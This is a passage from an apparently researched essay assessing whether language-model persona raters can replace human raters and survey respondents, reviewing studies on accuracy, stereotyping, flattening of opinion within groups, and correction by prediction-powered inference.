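In the main comparison, which used three of OpenAI's GPT models, one model estimate was more accurate than one human perspective-taker's estimate for all three gender groups. The human perspective-takers consistently underestimated how many people would object. The models had less bias and much less variance, though some slightly overestimated the number. The result was closer when the models were compared with direct raters. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

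That is a real saving for anyone who would otherwise collect one or two ratings per item, as is common. But matching a few group members doesn't take much accuracy, since three to five of them are typically off by 20 to 26 points in the table above. An estimate with that much error can help show which comments most women find toxic, but it can't settle whether 60% or 70% of them do.

The result also depended on the model and the prompt. Models from four developers differed enough that the choice of model could determine whether it or the human perspective-taker did better, and larger models were not always better. Adding definitions to the prompt generally reduced the error of OpenAI's open-weight models, mostly by shifting their bias, but adding three worked examples made GPT-5.1 worse. A researcher therefore needs some human ratings to find out which combination of model and prompt works.

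Models did even better against individual people in a study of everyday manners. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used a balanced sample of 555 Americans, who rated how appropriate a behavior was in a given setting, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. The study covered 555 such combinations, and each received about 40 ratings on a scale from 0 to 9. When GPT-4.5 was asked to estimate the average American rating for each combination, it was off by 0.68 points on average, and none of the 555 participants' own ratings came as close to the averages. Three later models came closer than at least 96% of participants.

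The participants, however, were asked only for their own ratings, not for an estimate of the average. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who judge what is appropriate are already reporting a shared norm. That may be true for belching in church, but it is much less plausible for a libertarian's opinion of a tax policy, which the libertarian may hold while knowing that most people disagree. The error formula also predicts that individuals will do badly in this comparison, because each one's score includes the full distance between their own opinion and the average.

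The models in the same study made some of the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while Americans gave it 6.43. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people took it to mean reading hymns and scripture, while the models treated it as ignoring the service. Across all 555 combinations, the errors of any two models correlated between 0.29 and 0.60, so averaging several models removes only part of the error. Amin and colleagues found that mixing models from different developers gave modest gains and often did worse than the best single model.

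### Where the advantage runs out

Amin and colleagues expected models to do worse for small or narrowly defined groups, since the training text contains less about them. They tested this on DICES-350, a second set of human ratings with more than 100 judgments per item on whether a chatbot's reply was safe. When they narrowed the group from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latino women, the error rose for all 16 models. Errors were also generally higher for less common racial and age groups.

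In one sequence, by contrast, several models became more accurate as the group narrowed from Gen Z to Gen Z men, and then to Gen Z men with no more than a high school education. Amin and colleagues suggest that this narrower group may be well represented in training text. The number of labels in a description is evidently only a rough guide to how accurate a model will be about the people described.

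Some of the extra error for small groups may come from the human ratings. In the toxicity data, if 70% of non-binary people would object to a comment, the average of 15 raters will typically be off by 12 points. With 55 raters, it will typically be off by 6. Even a perfect model would therefore appear less accurate for the non-binary group than for a group with 55 raters. The same problem affects DICES, because narrower groups contain fewer of its raters.

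Letting a model reason before it answers can make its estimates less accurate. In reasoning texts from two model families, Amin and colleagues found that the models often switched from estimating what the group would say to assessing whether the comment met the definition of toxicity. One comment included the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH". Alibaba's Qwen3 32B produced an argument that the comment did not target non-binary people, and estimated that 42% of them would find it toxic. The actual figure was 89%, apparently because people reacted to the hostility regardless of its target.

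In these cases reasoning lowered the estimates, which helped a smaller Qwen model that had been guessing too high and hurt models that were already guessing too low. On this evidence, letting willjgriff's personas reason before scoring would not necessarily have brought them closer to people, even though making them give a score before any explanation looks like a design flaw.

Amin and colleagues also tested discriminant validity, which here means whether a model can tell groups apart. Suppose 50% of men and 70% of non-binary people would object to a comment. A model that estimates 60% for both is only 10 points off each time, accurate enough to beat several direct raters, but it misses the difference between the groups. So for each comment, they subtracted one group's percentage from the other's, then correlated the estimated differences with the real ones.

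When comparing men with women, people and the best models did about equally well. Women and non-binary people hardly differed in their ratings, so there was little for anyone to detect. For men and non-binary people, human perspective-takers from those two groups reached a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 32B, 0.07 for Qwen3 32B with reasoning, and 0.08 for GPT-5.1 at its highest reasoning setting. Each of these three models differed significantly from people, with p-values of 0.02 to 0.03, but that is modest evidence because 19 models were tested. Of the 19, only GPT-5.1 with less reasoning came close to the human figure.

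Even the human correlation is low. This weakness matters for bridging scores because a rater that estimates every group's average fairly well but misses the differences between groups will make divisive answers look broadly acceptable. willjgriff's personas seem to have had the opposite fault. A rater can have either fault and still estimate group averages accurately.

### From estimating a share to holding a set of values

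Persona raters role-play members of a group, but no prompt in the toxicity study told a model to be a woman or to rate a comment as a woman would. Amin and colleagues think estimating a percentage is easier than role-playing individuals, because playing individuals well means reproducing the group's whole spread of opinion, while answering their question requires only the average. They also cite Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025), who found that models describe a group's range of opinions more accurately than they act it out.

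They also do not extend the result to values. They studied demographic groups' judgments of toxicity and chatbot safety, and they warn that, for political orientation and cultural values, their claim "should not be extrapolated without domain-specific validation". A researcher could use their format to ask a model what percentage of people who want a minimal state would find an answer acceptable. They did not try this, so their evidence supports persona raters only indirectly. It concerns one of the four possible targets, the group mean judgment, and was obtained without a persona.

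Studies that do put values in the prompt have mostly used questionnaires. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged 19 basic human values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. People who care a lot about independence, for example, tend to care about novelty too, and less about conformity. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model prompted with one of these values would also favor the compatible ones and give less weight to the conflicting ones.

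One study added a line to a standard 57-item questionnaire telling the model to "Answer as a person that is", followed by a phrase such as "obeying all rules and laws". It ran this prompt 300 times on each of six models, varying the value described, and mapped the correlations between values. It then compared the map with one based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. The mismatch score, where 0 is a perfect match, was between 0.10 and 0.23 with the value prompt and between 0.42 and 0.92 with the questionnaire alone. The value prompt also beat or tied prompts based on demographics, invented characters and names in 11 of 12 combinations of model and sampling setting.

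It worked because one phrase naming a value also shifted the models' answers about values the prompt never mentioned, in roughly the human pattern. The models scored the named value highest, neighboring values nearly as high, and opposite values lowest. This is encouraging for worldview personas.

In a follow-up, *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) extended this from values to behavior. They gave seven models personas with one dominant value each, then had them answer questionnaires on matters such as charity and helpfulness. The links between values and behavior resembled those in humans, with an average correlation of 0.59. The researchers also tried several ways of mixing personas into a population. Up to 53% of people have no single dominant value, and the best mix represented them with the model running without a persona. That mix had an average similarity to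 the human value map of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for a mix with equal numbers of each persona.

Both studies used personas made of values, like the food-stall persona, but neither measured any of the four targets. They show that the relationships between answers are humanlike across a simulated population. Correlations can't reveal exaggeration, because doubling everyone's distance from the average leaves every correlation unchanged, so a set of personas could match the human circle perfectly and still be twice as extreme as people. A model may also have learned the circle from psychology papers, since Schwartz's theory is famous. Knowing that tradition and novelty conflict is useful background for rating a chatbot's answer about immigration, but it is far from enough to predict the score a traditionalist would give that answer.

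### Values taken from real people

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the group mean judgment. The researchers turned real World Values Survey respondents' answers to ten questions, on subjects such as religion, authority and family, into short sentences beginning with "You". A model then answered 35 other survey questions as each respondent, and the researchers averaged the answers by country. They tested a dozen models on ten countries, nine of them chosen for their unusual positions on a map of cultural values.

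For most combinations of model and country, these personas predicted the country's average answers better than prompts that gave only the country or a demographic profile. The gains were largest for countries such as Ghana, which probably appear rarely in training text. Adding nationality improved demographic personas a lot but value personas only a little, which suggests that the values already included much of the information in the country label.

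The wording of the values also mattered. The researchers had another model write the sentences to block obvious but unwarranted inferences. For example, a sentence about disapproving of homosexuality should not make the persona conservative on everything. Errors grew without these hedges, which suggests that models tend to expand one stated opinion into a whole stereotype and that careful wording can limit this. The prompts from willjgriff did nearly the opposite by telling each persona to look for objections and not to be balanced.

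The personas still showed flattening. Abels and colleagues corrected it by spreading out the model's probabilities for each answer, then reweighting them to keep the average the same. They used human answers to the other questions to choose how much to spread the probabilities, and the simulated spread then closely matched the human one. The method can therefore estimate a group's mean and, when calibrated with human data, its spread, but Abels and colleagues do not claim that it predicts individuals.

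This is the best support so far for writing values into a persona, but the method had two advantages that most persona raters lack. Its values came from a real sample of each country's people, in the right proportions, and some test questions were close to the source material. For example, the sentences covered attitudes to religion, and one test question asked how important religion is in the respondent's life.

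### Ranking systems by how well they represent people

The remaining thing to estimate is how AI systems rank. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how many of the reasonable views on a question a model's answer represents. They recruited 1,209 Americans and gave each three questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on other people's statements. The researchers used the votes to group participants by viewpoint. A model's score is the share of viewpoints whose holders rated its answer at least 4 on average.

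The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict participants' ratings on the 15 most political questions. The prompt included the participant's own written view and their ratings of the seven other answers to the same question, but no worldview. The predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Using the average of the participant's seven other ratings as the prediction was off by 0.70, so the language model added little. In an early trial, a prompt with only demographic facts had an average error of 1.38.

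Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between the automated and human rankings of the eight systems, where 1 would mean the same order. They recommend using the automated version as a cheap first filter and having people judge the finalists. This appears to be the best evidence that a model can replace a human panel for comparing AI systems.

The figure is much weaker than it looks. It is the average of eight correlations, each calculated after replacing the human ratings of one system with predictions and recalculating the ranking. Seven of the eight scores in every ranking therefore still came from human raters. A judge that put the remaining system in a random place would average about 0.84 on this test.

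The published scores allow a harder test, in which the automated judge ranks all eight systems at once. Its ranking has a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human one, mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with the judge and seventh with people. Three of the judge's top four were also in the human top four, where chance would give two, so the judge may be somewhat useful as a filter. The human scores were close together, ranging from 0.22 to 0.36, and only two systems differed significantly from the average, so a second human panel might have changed the order too.

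## The case against: a role-played worldview may be an outsider's picture of it

Critics doubt that a model's estimate reflects what a group's members think, even imperfectly, as the argument from variance assumes. They argue that the model has mostly learned what other people write about the group, so a libertarian persona gives the rating that a non-libertarian would expect from a libertarian. On many items, that rating will match the one an actual libertarian would give. The two will differ where a group's reputation differs from its opinions, which is likely on the contested subjects for which researchers want a panel of worldviews.

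### Where an outsider's picture would come from

Most text on the internet carries no label for its author's identity. A libertarian's review of a toaster, for example, doesn't show that its author is a libertarian. The word "libertarian" appears mainly in jokes, news about libertarian politicians and arguments about libertarianism, and many of the people who write these are not libertarians.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue that because training text rarely links a passage to its author's identity, a model answering as a member of a group draws on text about the group as well as text by its members. They call the likely result, an outsider's picture of the group, misportrayal. They tested four models in studies with 3,200 people and 16 demographic identities, comparing the models' answers with those of each group's members and those of outsiders imitating the group. For some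 groups, the models' answers were closer to the imitations than to the members' answers. Most studies compare personas only with members, which can show that a persona is wrong but not that it makes an outsider's mistakes.

A model that has learned what sets a group apart may also give its persona views that most of the group rejects. Suppose 30% of libertarians would abolish food-safety inspections, compared with 3% of other people. The view is then ten times as common among libertarians, so it is strong evidence that someone is a libertarian, and it will often appear near the word "libertarian" in text. But it is a poor guess about any particular libertarian, because 70% of them reject it. The evidence for this mechanism is indirect, since it comes mostly from personas' answers and not from examining the models' internals.

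People also exaggerate when they answer as a typical member of a political group. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012), Graham, Nosek and Haidt had 2,212 Americans fill in a questionnaire about moral concerns such as fairness, loyalty and respect for authority, either for themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative would. The imitations got the direction of the real differences right but made them too large. Liberals and conservatives both exaggerated their own side as well as the other.

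That last finding complicates the critics' argument, because it means text written by insiders can contain the caricature too. A model trained only on what conservatives write about conservatives might still produce personas that are too conservative. The finding also suggests that some of the exaggeration comes from the request to answer as a typical member, whether a person or a model receives it. The fault is then less specific to models, but the ratings are no better, because the people a persona replaces would answer as themselves.

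### Too far apart and too much alike

Personas can exaggerate the distance between groups, flatten the variety within a group, or do both. In this invented example, five libertarians and five collectivists rate the same answer from 1 to 5, and three sets of personas rate it as stand-ins for them.

| | Libertarians | Collectivists | Gap between means | SD within each group | Variation explained by group |
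|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 13% |
| Flattened personas | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Exaggerated personas | 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 | 2, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 45% |
| Personas with both faults | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 89% |

The last column shows eta-squared, a common measure of stereotyping, which is the variance between the two group means divided by the total variance. It rises when the groups move apart, but also when the members of each group become more alike. The flattened and exaggerated personas have nearly the same value, although the flattened ones estimate both group means perfectly.

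Both faults can appear even when the model has perfect information about the groups. Suppose 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals agree with a statement. A model that gives the most likely answer for each simulated person will have every conservative agree and every liberal disagree. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to 100, and all disagreement within each group disappears. Asking for percentages, as Amin and colleagues did, would avoid this problem, but it would not correct a model that wrongly estimates that 90% of conservatives agree.

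So a study can find exaggerated personas even when the model's picture of a worldview isn't a caricature. The researcher also has to check whether the model was reporting the most likely answer, and whether its instructions favored extreme scores, as the worldview panel's rule about 1s and 2s did.

### Rating texts as a member of a group

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested personas on a task close to rating chatbot answers. It used 43,402 human ratings of 7,210 texts, which scored how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite workplace emails were, all on five-point scales. The raters had reported their gender, age, race and education. Twenty-three open-weight models rated the same texts, first without a persona and then with profiles giving one or two of those attributes.

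For each text, Occhipinti and colleagues read off the probability that a model assigned to each of the five ratings. They compared these probabilities with the shares of the group's raters who chose each rating, using the earth mover's distance. This is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how many steps it has to move. If P(k) and Q(k) are the shares of the two distributions at or below rating k, then

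distance = |P(1) − Q(1)| + |P(2) − Q(2)| + |P(3) − Q(3)| + |P(4) − Q(4)|

similarity = 1 − distance / 4

A similarity of 1 means that the two distributions match perfectly, and 0 means that they are entirely at opposite ends of the scale.

One comment in the data shows why they did not just compare averages. Two men rated its offensiveness 2 and two rated it 3, while the four women gave it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but the four differences in the formula are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25. These add up to 1, so the similarity between the men and women is only 0.75.

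The comment was a profane complaint about men telling women what to do with their bodies. Given a woman's profile, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". It apparently played a woman who would agree with the comment and so not mind it. That matches two of the four women but not the other two, though four people are far too few to show what women in general would say.

Without a profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Adding a profile should correct this for other groups. It brought 10 of the 11 base models, which have only learned to continue text, closer to the human groups on average. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to act as assistants, profiles brought five closer, made no difference to two and moved the other five further away.

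Although the average for the tuned models doesn't show it, profiles moved them slightly closer to White raters and men, and further from Black raters, Asian raters and women. A researcher trying to represent minority raters would therefore have done better without the profiles. The largest drop was on offensiveness, where telling a tuned model to rate as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black raters by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30% of the probability one step further from where it should be. For Black women, the drop was 0.087.

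Occhipinti and colleagues then compared how far each profile shifted a model's average rating with how far the group's real ratings differed from the average of all raters. Here are their results for offensiveness, with the five-point scale converted to a 0-to-1 scale.

| Group | Real difference from all raters | Shift in base models | Shift in tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.080 |
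| White | −0.018 | −0.070 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | −0.031 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | −0.026 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.044 | −0.004 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than average by 0.052, or about a fifth of a point on the original scale. Giving the tuned models a Black profile raised their ratings by 0.080, about one and a half times as much. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but giving the tuned models a woman's profile raised their ratings by 0.039.

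Adding any profile at all may move a model's ratings, so these shifts may combine that general effect with the effect of the particular profile. Subtracting one profile's shift from another's removes what the two have in common. The gap between real Black and White raters is 0.070. The gap between the corresponding profiles is 0.075 in the base models, which is very close, and 0.106 in the tuned models. The base models also produce a smaller spurious difference between women and men, 0.018 compared with 0.043 in the tuned models.

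That supports Occhipinti and colleagues' conclusion that instruction tuning is a likely source of the problem. It also fits Amin and colleagues' finding that tuning made two models' estimates steadier but more biased. Tuning also seems to contribute to flattening. On a scale from 0 (certainty about one of the five ratings) to 1 (an even spread across all five), base models averaged 0.919 and tuned models 0.274.

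Switching to base models isn't an obvious remedy, though. Before profiles were added, the tuned models' similarity to human raters was 0.077 higher because they judged the texts better. That advantage is larger than most of the harm the profiles did. Base models also got some group differences backward. Asian raters found the emails less polite than average, but an Asian profile raised politeness ratings in both kinds of model, especially the base models.

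A profile can even bring a model's ratings closer to a group's without conveying anything about that group. The models rated the emails as much less polite than people did, 0.38 on average against 0.58. Profiles tended to raise these ratings, which improved the match, but only 5 of the 11 profiles moved them in the direction the group actually differed. This is a good reason to insist on discriminant validity when testing a persona, since the upward shift would have passed a test of convergent validity alone.

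Persona raters might do better than these results suggest, because the study has several limits. The largest models had 70 billion parameters and are well behind today's best, although size made no difference to how much a profile helped. Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's distribution for a single text is very rough. The profiles also contained no values. Race and gender are weak guides to what someone finds offensive, as the small real differences in the table show, so they gave a model little accurate information, much less than a description of someone's political philosophy would.

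### When the profile includes politics

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) partly test that reply in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, because their American profiles included political views and party as well as age, sex, race, education and region. Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models) predicted how real respondents had answered 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The models also answered 16 questions from the World Values Survey, using profiles with country and demographic facts but no politics.

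Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in answers each attribute explained, for people and for models. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% for people and as much as 67% for models. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories.

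The models overstated the real bearing that politics has on attitudes to gender roles. They also treated politics as nearly as decisive for confidence in banks, where it has very little bearing. A persona with this fault holds its group's known opinions too strongly and also extends them to subjects on which the group has no common opinion. This is a serious problem for anyone using a worldview panel to find out which answers are divisive.

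As the invented ratings showed, though, this measure can't distinguish exaggeration from flattening. Even if the average answers of the political categories were three times as far apart in the model as in reality, the spread within each category would still have to shrink to about a quarter of its real size to raise the explained share from 1.5% to 67%. Much of the forty-fold difference could therefore be flattening.

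Chen and colleagues also measured the gaps between groups directly and found that they were larger among simulated people than among real ones. For Sonnet 4.6, the median simulated gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real one in the American data and 2.5 times in the international data. In the worst case, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points on whether the government should provide for everyone, but the simulated people differed by 74 points.

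In their main prompt, Chen and colleagues asked for a single answer from a specific person, which encourages the model to give the most likely one. When they asked for the probability of each answer instead, the models reproduced the overall shares of answers far better. The models still overstated the attributes' importance, so the single-answer format doesn't seem to be the whole cause. With the probability prompt on the American data, the more capable Sonnet 4.6 overstated it more than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did.

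They also compared the models with a simple lookup table, which returns the most common answer among real people with similar characteristics. No model beat the table at predicting individuals' answers. On the American questions, the best model tied with it at 59% correct. On the international questions, the table scored 39%, while the models' single answers scored between 17% and 25%. The comparison is a little unfair to persona raters, because the table needs human answers to the same question, and researchers turn to personas when they have none. But where those answers exist, a persona is useful only if it offers something the table doesn't.

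### Simulated survey respondents

Pollsters have reached similar conclusions with digital twins. In September 2026, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, compared simulated respondents with high-quality polls for Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization. They found that the simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially likely to be wrong about Republicans and Black adults. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same study, they report that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The simulated public therefore had both of the faults shown in the last row of the invented example.

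The errors about Republicans are the most relevant to worldview personas, because a panel that is less accurate about one side than the other produces distorted bridging scores.

In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris reports the size of such errors in tests at Verasight, a survey firm with a commercial interest in human respondents. The average error ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points for the whole population, depending on the model, and was 8 points for demographic subgroups. Errors were larger on questions the models' training data did not cover.

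An average error of 8 points is bad by a pollster's standards but quite good by the standard of the previous section's argument. If a group is evenly divided on a question, a random sample of about 25 members also gives an average error of 8 points, and few researchers collect 25 ratings per group for every item.

But errors of the same size needn't be equally harmful. The errors of 25 random people point in different directions on different questions and largely cancel out over a long list of items. A model that always portrays Republicans as more extreme than they are will make the same mistake throughout. Verasight later tried to build the strongest simulation it could. The simulation reproduced the broad pattern of partisan opinion on a narrow set of prominent political questions, but still failed systematically on almost everything else and within subgroups. This is the result to expect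 if the critics are right about the mechanism, because people write most often about what each party thinks on prominent questions, which don't include how a chatbot should answer a particular question about food stalls.

Pew Research Center accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more closely, but it considers asking real people about their views to be the point of polling. Wang and colleagues likewise object to replacing marginalized people's accounts of their own lives with other people's accounts. Both objections are reasons to involve people even if personas turn out to be valid, so they don't bear on whether the ratings are correct.

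### Unequal errors in Singapore

If models know groups mainly through what others have written, they should do worse for groups with less text about them, or less text in English. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences within Singapore in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* They took 2,012 Singaporeans' answers to 214 World Values Survey questions and divided the respondents into 98 overlapping subgroups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion. The model's task was to answer as a typical member of a subgroup, such as Chinese Buddhists, and give that subgroup's most common answer.

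GPT-4.1, by now an old model, was right 57.4% of the time on the 48 subgroups that the researchers set aside for testing. That figure understates how close its answers were, because some questions have ten possible answers and a near miss counts as wrong. On average, its answers were off by 18% of the scale's length. But 49 of the 214 questions had the same most common answer in every subgroup, so a model could get those right without distinguishing Malays from Chinese.

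The models were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. Seven smaller open-weight models averaged 49% accuracy for Chinese Singaporeans aged 16 to 24, but 38% for Malays aged 35 to 44. Some of these groups had only a few dozen respondents, which makes their most common answer less certain. But Tan and colleagues found no overall relationship between a subgroup's size and how clearly its most common answer led the others, so small samples probably don't explain the whole pattern.

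Further training on survey answers raised the seven models' average accuracy by 17 percentage points. One of them, Sailor2-8B, a model for Southeast Asian languages, rose from 36% to 72%, well above GPT-4.1. The test subgroups were combinations, such as ethnicity with religion, that were missing from the training data. But that data contained other subgroups' answers to the same 214 questions, including the answers of each ethnicity and each religion separately. A model could have gained a lot just by learning the usual answer to each question in Singapore, so the improvement is weak evidence that training on human data makes a persona better at rating items that no human has rated.

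Tan and colleagues also warn that training widened the disparity between subgroups when they measured the size of the errors. This is true in relative terms. In the breakdown by age and ethnicity, the smallest error was 26% below the largest before training and 33% below it afterward. But every subgroup's error fell, so even the worst-served groups were better represented than before. The absolute difference between the largest and smallest errors also shrank slightly, from 0.081 to 0.070 of the scale.

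### A questionnaire where the groups were not exaggerated

In these studies, role-playing models often exaggerate the differences between groups, but not always. In their August 2026 audit of simulated Lithuanian employees, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one line of a profile at a time and measured how far the answers moved. Switching between a managerial and a non-managerial role moved them by 0.49 standard deviations, while real managers and non-managers differed by 0.46. Changing education moved them by 0.33, less than the real difference of 0.44. Changing gender moved them by only 0.06.

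The questionnaire's subject probably affected the result. It covered attitudes to change at work, engagement and job performance, and people write far fewer polemics about middle managers' opinions than about conservatives' opinions. Each persona also included up to 11 pieces of information, so the model did not have to rely on a single label. The differences among the real employees are uncertain too, because there were only 263 of them. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that any label in a prompt will produce a caricature.

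The same personas also failed in a way that comparing group averages would have missed. In their audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested whether answers to 68 questions fitted together as they do in people. They combined several checks into one score, covering how often each answer occurred, how answers to different questions correlated, how consistently related questions measured the same thing, and whether groups differed in the right direction. The best of 37 models scored 0.81. A statistical simulation fitted to other employees' answers, with no language model, scored 0.82, and the real answers of the 100 people being simulated scored 0.89.

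The simulated answers were too coherent. The audit tested for indirect relationships, in which one attitude affects performance through another. Seven of these did not reliably appear in the human data, but four of the seven appeared in the simulated data. A statistical predictor trained on simulated employees did worse on real ones than guessing the average for everyone. Neither telling the models to avoid bias nor showing them examples of real people's answers closed the gap.

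Worldview personas may also be too coherent. A real libertarian may support food inspections after getting sick from a bad oyster, but a persona has only its principles to base its ratings on. This problem concerns how consistent one respondent's answers are, whereas flattening concerns how much respondents differ from each other. But it would have the same cause as the confidence-in-banks result, which is that the model derives too many opinions from too few facts about a person.

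### Whether written-out values escape the problem

Nearly all of this evidence concerns personas built at least partly from demographic labels, and defenders can reasonably say that values are different. Given a demographic label, the model has to guess the person's values before it can guess the rating, and a persona made of values removes the first guess. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, an early critique of ChatGPT personas by Bisbee and colleagues, offers some support for this. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) summarize the study as finding that the models did worse when the profiles left out party and ideology.

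The model still has to make the second guess, however, and the results from Chen and colleagues suggest that it can go badly wrong. Their profiles stated each person's political views, and the models still derived an opinion about banks that those views don't imply. Abels and colleagues saw a similar tendency in their value personas and had to restrain it with careful wording. When the prompt states a person's values, the model doesn't have to infer them, but it also has less basis for moderating them, since the prompt contains nothing else about the person.

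The group's name may cause some of the caricature, as it did for the party personas of Michailidis and colleagues. If the name causes most of the caricature, a prompt describing a preference for limited government should produce milder ratings than the same prompt with the word "libertarian" added. If the ratings are just as extreme without the word, the caricature comes from the values themselves, and describing the values instead of naming the group will not remove it.

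Even a persona that passes such a test may not stay valid. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* reports that small changes in wording altered the distribution of simulated answers, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over a three-month period. A developer can change a model without changing its name, so a libertarian persona that a researcher validated in the spring may give different answers by the summer.

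## The conditional view: persona ratings corrected and limited by human data

One answer to these doubts is to keep collecting a few human ratings and use them to correct the persona's scores. On this conditional view, persona ratings are usable for a stated purpose once someone has checked and corrected them against human ratings, rather than valid or invalid in general. Hullman and colleagues give the fullest argument for this view, but they write about simulated participants in surveys and experiments, not raters of chatbot answers.

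### Resemblance and calibration

Researchers usually justify using simulated people by showing that a model's answers match human answers in one study, then use the model alone in a related study. The evidence of a match might be that both sets of answers show an effect in the same direction, that they correlate, or that readers can't tell them apart. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation and think it is often good enough for exploration, such as choosing which of many questions to put to real people. They argue that it can't support a firm conclusion about people, because it doesn't measure the model's error in the new study.

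A check of this kind can also miss an important fault. Hullman and colleagues cite Cui, Li and Zhou (2025), who had models repeat 156 experiments from psychology and management. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects in the original studies, but, depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. The first figure alone would overstate how well the models simulated people, because it partly reflects their tendency to produce significant effects whether or not people had shown them.

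Persona ratings can replace human ones without correction only if two conditions hold. Hullman and colleagues take both from Ludwig and colleagues (2025). The items must be absent from the model's training data, or its accuracy on them will overstate its accuracy on new ones. The model's errors must also be unrelated to whatever the researcher is comparing. If a persona rates GPT's answers slightly too low and Grok's slightly too high, its average over both can be correct while the comparison between them is wrong. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues (2024), labels that were right 90% of the time led to 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

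The first condition is hard to check because developers of the largest models seldom publish their training data. Checking the second requires people to rate the same items that the personas were supposed to rate in their place.

Statistical calibration requires less of the personas, because the researcher assumes they are wrong and corrects for their error. The researcher collects human ratings for a random sample of the items, measures the personas' error on that sample, and corrects the overall estimate by that amount. The human-rated items must be a fair sample of all the items, and the model must not have learned from those human ratings. The result is an estimate with a margin of error, which a resemblance check can't provide.

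### Correcting an average, step by step

The best-known method is prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose a libertarian persona rates 1,000 chatbot answers and gives them an average of 2.4. The researcher picks 100 of the answers at random and has a libertarian rate each one. On those 100, the human rating is higher than the persona's by 0.9 on average. Then

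corrected mean = persona mean on all answers + mean gap on the sampled answers = 2.4 + 0.9 = 3.3

The same correction can be calculated from the human average. Suppose that on the 100 sampled answers the persona averaged 2.5 and the people 3.4. The persona's mean over all the answers is 2.4, so the sample happened to contain answers it scored 0.1 higher than average. Subtracting that 0.1 from the human average gives the corrected mean, 3.4 − (2.5 − 2.4) = 3.3. The persona contributes only this small adjustment. If it had scored every answer a full point lower, its overall mean would be 1.4 and its gap from the people on the sample would be 1.9, but the corrected mean would still be 3.3. So a persona can be much too harsh, as willjgriff's Libertarian was, without biasing the corrected average.

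The persona rated all 1,000 answers, so its mean is known exactly. The corrected mean is still uncertain because the gap between the persona's ratings and libertarians' ratings was measured on only 100 answers. Its standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is roughly the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the square root of 100. If libertarians' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, their 100 ratings alone give a standard error of 0.12. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.8, the corrected mean has a standard error of 0.08. Reducing that error further would require more human ratings or a persona whose scores rise and fall more closely with people's.

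The gaps don't always vary less than the ratings. Let H be the standard deviation of the human ratings, P that of the persona's ratings, and r the correlation between the two. Then

variance of the gaps = H² + P² − 2rHP

The variance of the gaps is smaller than H² only if r is greater than P / 2H. With H at 1.2 and P at 1.0, r has to exceed 0.42. The six worldview correlations in willjgriff's project averaged 0.28. At that level the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.33, and the corrected mean is less precise than the mean of the 100 human ratings alone. A persona whose ratings swing between the ends of the scale has a larger P and needs a higher correlation. If P is 1.5, r has to exceed 0.63.

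Hullman and colleagues describe a later version of PPI that avoids this problem by shrinking the persona's contribution. It multiplies the adjustment by a number λ (unrelated to the λ in the bridging score), which the researcher sets to make the result as precise as possible:

corrected mean = human mean − λ × (persona mean on the sample − persona mean on all answers)

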